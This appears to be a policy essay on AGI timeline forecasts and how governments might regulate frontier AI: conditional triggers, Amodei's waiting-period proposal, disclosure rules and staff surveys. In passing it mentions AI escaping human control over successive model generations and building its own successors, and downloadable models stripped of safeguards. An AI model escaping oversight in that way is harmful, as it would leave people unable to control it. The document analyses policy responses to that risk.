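In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and described a race with China for the survival of the free world. He was raising money for an investment fund based on the same ideas. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) warned that leaders who believe such a race will be decided within a few years could justify almost anything to win it. They might nationalise the labs, shut out foreign researchers or ban some large models. Kannegieter compared this to the Cold War, when fear of communism ruined careers at home and helped lead the United States into Vietnam.

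Kannegieter argued that such desperate measures would be unnecessary with another decade, which researchers and diplomats could use to make AI safer and build trust between countries.

The article's technical case against 2027 looks weaker now than when it was published. It stated that language models can't reason, citing GPT-4's failures at arithmetic with five-digit numbers. But its warning about policy rests on a separate claim about how governments behave when they think they have no time.

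Supporters of emergency measures can reply that a forecast isn't false just because leaders might misuse it. If AGI really is a year away, a plan that needs ten years of diplomacy will take too long. The threshold rule partly answers this objection. Nationalising an industry is extremely costly, so it needs a high probability, and "as soon as 2027" doesn't imply one. An emergency measure also has to avert a loss. If a crash programme to beat China made people more likely to lose control of AI, *L* would be negative, and a higher probability of early AGI would make the programme a worse idea.

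### Planning for many dates

Governments can prepare for both early and late dates. Forecasters disagree, and most spread their own probability over many years. Clark, for example, put about 60% on a date by the end of 2028, shortly before the current presidential term ends, and 40% on later or never. An administration that prepared only for the likelier case would leave its successors unprepared for the other.

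A policymaker given a forecast of "between 2027 and 2045" can't plan only for 2045, even if that year is the most convenient. Later dates also need their own plans, because the world will have changed by then. By 2035, different companies may lead AI, and China may make its own advanced chips. Rules written around today's companies could fail, while work that takes a decade to produce results, such as training safety researchers or building up an agency, could be very valuable.

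The best objection to planning for the whole range of dates is that governments have limited money and attention, so they may not prepare properly for any of them. Early dates arguably deserve more effort than their probability suggests, because there is less time to prepare for them. Much of that work would also still be useful if automation came late, whereas a programme that only starts to produce results in 2035 would not help if automation came in 2028. So it makes sense to prepare for the whole range but put extra effort into the early dates.

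### What does waiting cost?

Officials often prefer to wait for better evidence. Whether they should depends on what they would learn and what could happen in the meantime. Suppose there is a 50% chance that automation arrives within the next few years, including a 20% chance that it arrives within one year. Suppose also that a measure averts a loss of 20 only if it is in force before automation arrives. The table shows the measure's expected benefit minus its cost.

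| | Act now | Wait a year and learn for certain whether automation is coming | Wait a year and learn nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure costing 1 | 9 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Measure costing 8 | 2 | 3.6 | 0 |

The cheap measure is worth taking immediately, even if waiting a year would settle the question. The expensive one is worth delaying if the wait would settle it. If the government learned only that automation hadn't arrived, the probability would drop to 37.5%, just below the 40% threshold, and the government would abandon a measure that had been worth taking a year earlier.

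Real evidence falls somewhere in between, so a government that wants to wait should also pay for research that produces better evidence in the meantime. It can choose measures that are easy to undo, such as laws that expire unless Congress renews them. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly recommended in *Principles for the AGI Race* choosing principles that limit the damage if you turn out to be wrong.

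### Rules that wait for a measurement

Congress could also pass a rule now that takes effect only if AI research speeds up by a certain amount. Legislators who disagree about when that will happen could all vote for it, since the sceptics expect that it will never apply.

Take the measure that costs 8 and averts a loss of 20. Suppose the trigger goes off in 90% of the cases where automation is coming, in time to help, and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. The rule is worth passing if

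0.9 × p × (20 − 8) > 0.2 × (1 − p) × 8

The measure with the trigger is worth supporting whenever *p* is above about 13%, compared with 40% without it. At a probability of 20%, a senator should reject the unconditional version and support the conditional one. The error rates are invented, but even a mediocre trigger helps a lot, because it usually spares the public the cost of the measure when the forecast is wrong.

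The acceleration is hard to measure. METR saw much of Anthropic's internal data and still thought that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate would be unsurprising. If a law set the trigger at exactly twice the old rate, lawyers could argue for years about whether a company had reached it. A legislature could instead attach mild duties to a low estimate and stricter ones to a high estimate. It should also have someone other than the company measure the acceleration, since Anthropic had its own reasons to find that it was still below two.

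Policymakers also need a way to switch a trigger off. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes Amodei's advice that the search for evidence must be able to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) preferred to focus on capabilities. They interpreted the July letter as a request to control when anyone in a country may develop AI above a specified level of capability. They called their proposals tentative, having spent less than a week on them. They also responded to the usual worry about China, arguing that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal.

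### Amodei's proposals

The most detailed recent plan from an insider is the one that Amodei published on November 30, 2026. It has five parts, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises, and it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, not only when they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
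- The government or licensed testers would examine models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at large banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

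None of these depends on a date. Amodei wrote only that AI "may be capable" of building its successor without human help "in the near future". A reader who thinks his timelines are too short can still judge the plan on its merits, and two of its parts would gradually replace his word with other people's findings.

The newest idea is a waiting period before a new model can be used in research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes a proposal to start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. The burden depends partly on how much AI contributes to research. It is small if AI contributes little and heavy if AI does most of the research, but that is also when the danger of runaway progress is greatest.

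Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap between the two figures to pressure from competitors and investors. Amodei had already argued that even a short delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which put it at some disadvantage because competing American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

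Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop, thought the offer hopelessly inadequate. If AI needs six more generations to escape human control, six 14-day waits would delay that by only 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, which is enough time for a legislature to act, though probably not if it hasn't started. Häggström also objected that Amodei wouldn't adopt the longer wait unless competitors did the same. But a company that waits alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, which is the usual argument for a law.

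Other critics distrust Amodei more than his plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and about to sell shares. Karpf was responding to Amodei's September essay, and the November plan partly meets his objection by giving an agency real power over Anthropic. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks bases his charge of regulatory capture on fixed costs that small developers can't absorb. Limiting the law to frontier companies would spare most small developers, but it would also exempt small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

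### Disclosure and staff surveys

Requiring companies to publish information burdens them less than restricting what they do. Anthropic chose to release its figures on AI-written code in June, and it could stop if the numbers became embarrassing. A law could require every frontier lab to report the same few figures each quarter, including how much computing power goes to experiments and how often AI agents complete research tasks of a given length. Forecasters could then base their arguments on the same data.

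California already has a transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how the state implements it will affect AI policy well beyond California. By June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough and wanted the government to test AI models much as it does airplanes. He wanted the mandatory tests to cover automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

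Europe's experience shows how a disclosure rule can fail. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents. Yet OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and has not said whether it reported the June breach of an Australian health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* attributes the lack of reporting partly to uncertainty about which incidents the law covers. A rule requiring labs to report "dramatic" research acceleration would need to define that term much more clearly.

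Disclosure still wouldn't show what lab employees expect. To find out, an independent body could survey a random sample of research staff at every frontier lab twice a year. It would ask for the probability of one fixed milestone by several dates, using the same wording each time. If all 400 people in a sample answered, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. The independent body would have to publish how many refused.

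The survey should also include questions that will be settled within six months, such as whether a model will reach a certain benchmark score. Each person could answer under a code number, so the pollster could calculate Brier scores without knowing anyone's name. After two or three years, readers could compare the forecasts of staff who had predicted well with those of everyone else. The survey should inform laws but not trigger them automatically, because employees might change their answers if they knew those answers would set off regulation.

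### Before citing an insider

Until such surveys exist, journalists and legislators will go on quoting individuals. Anyone who does so should be able to answer six questions:

1. Who said it, what is their job, and were they speaking for themselves or for the company?
2. Which milestone did they mean?
3. What probability did they give, and by what date? If they gave none, was it a target, a warning or only a possibility?
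4. What do they stand to gain or lose if people believe them?
5. What did they predict earlier, and how did it turn out?
6. What evidence did they give, and can anyone outside the company check it?

The answers often fit into a few lines, as in this example: "In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a personal estimate of about a 60% chance that a model would be able to train its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which benefits if investors expect rapid progress. He relied mainly on published research and benchmarks, and he has no earlier forecast of that milestone to compare with this one."
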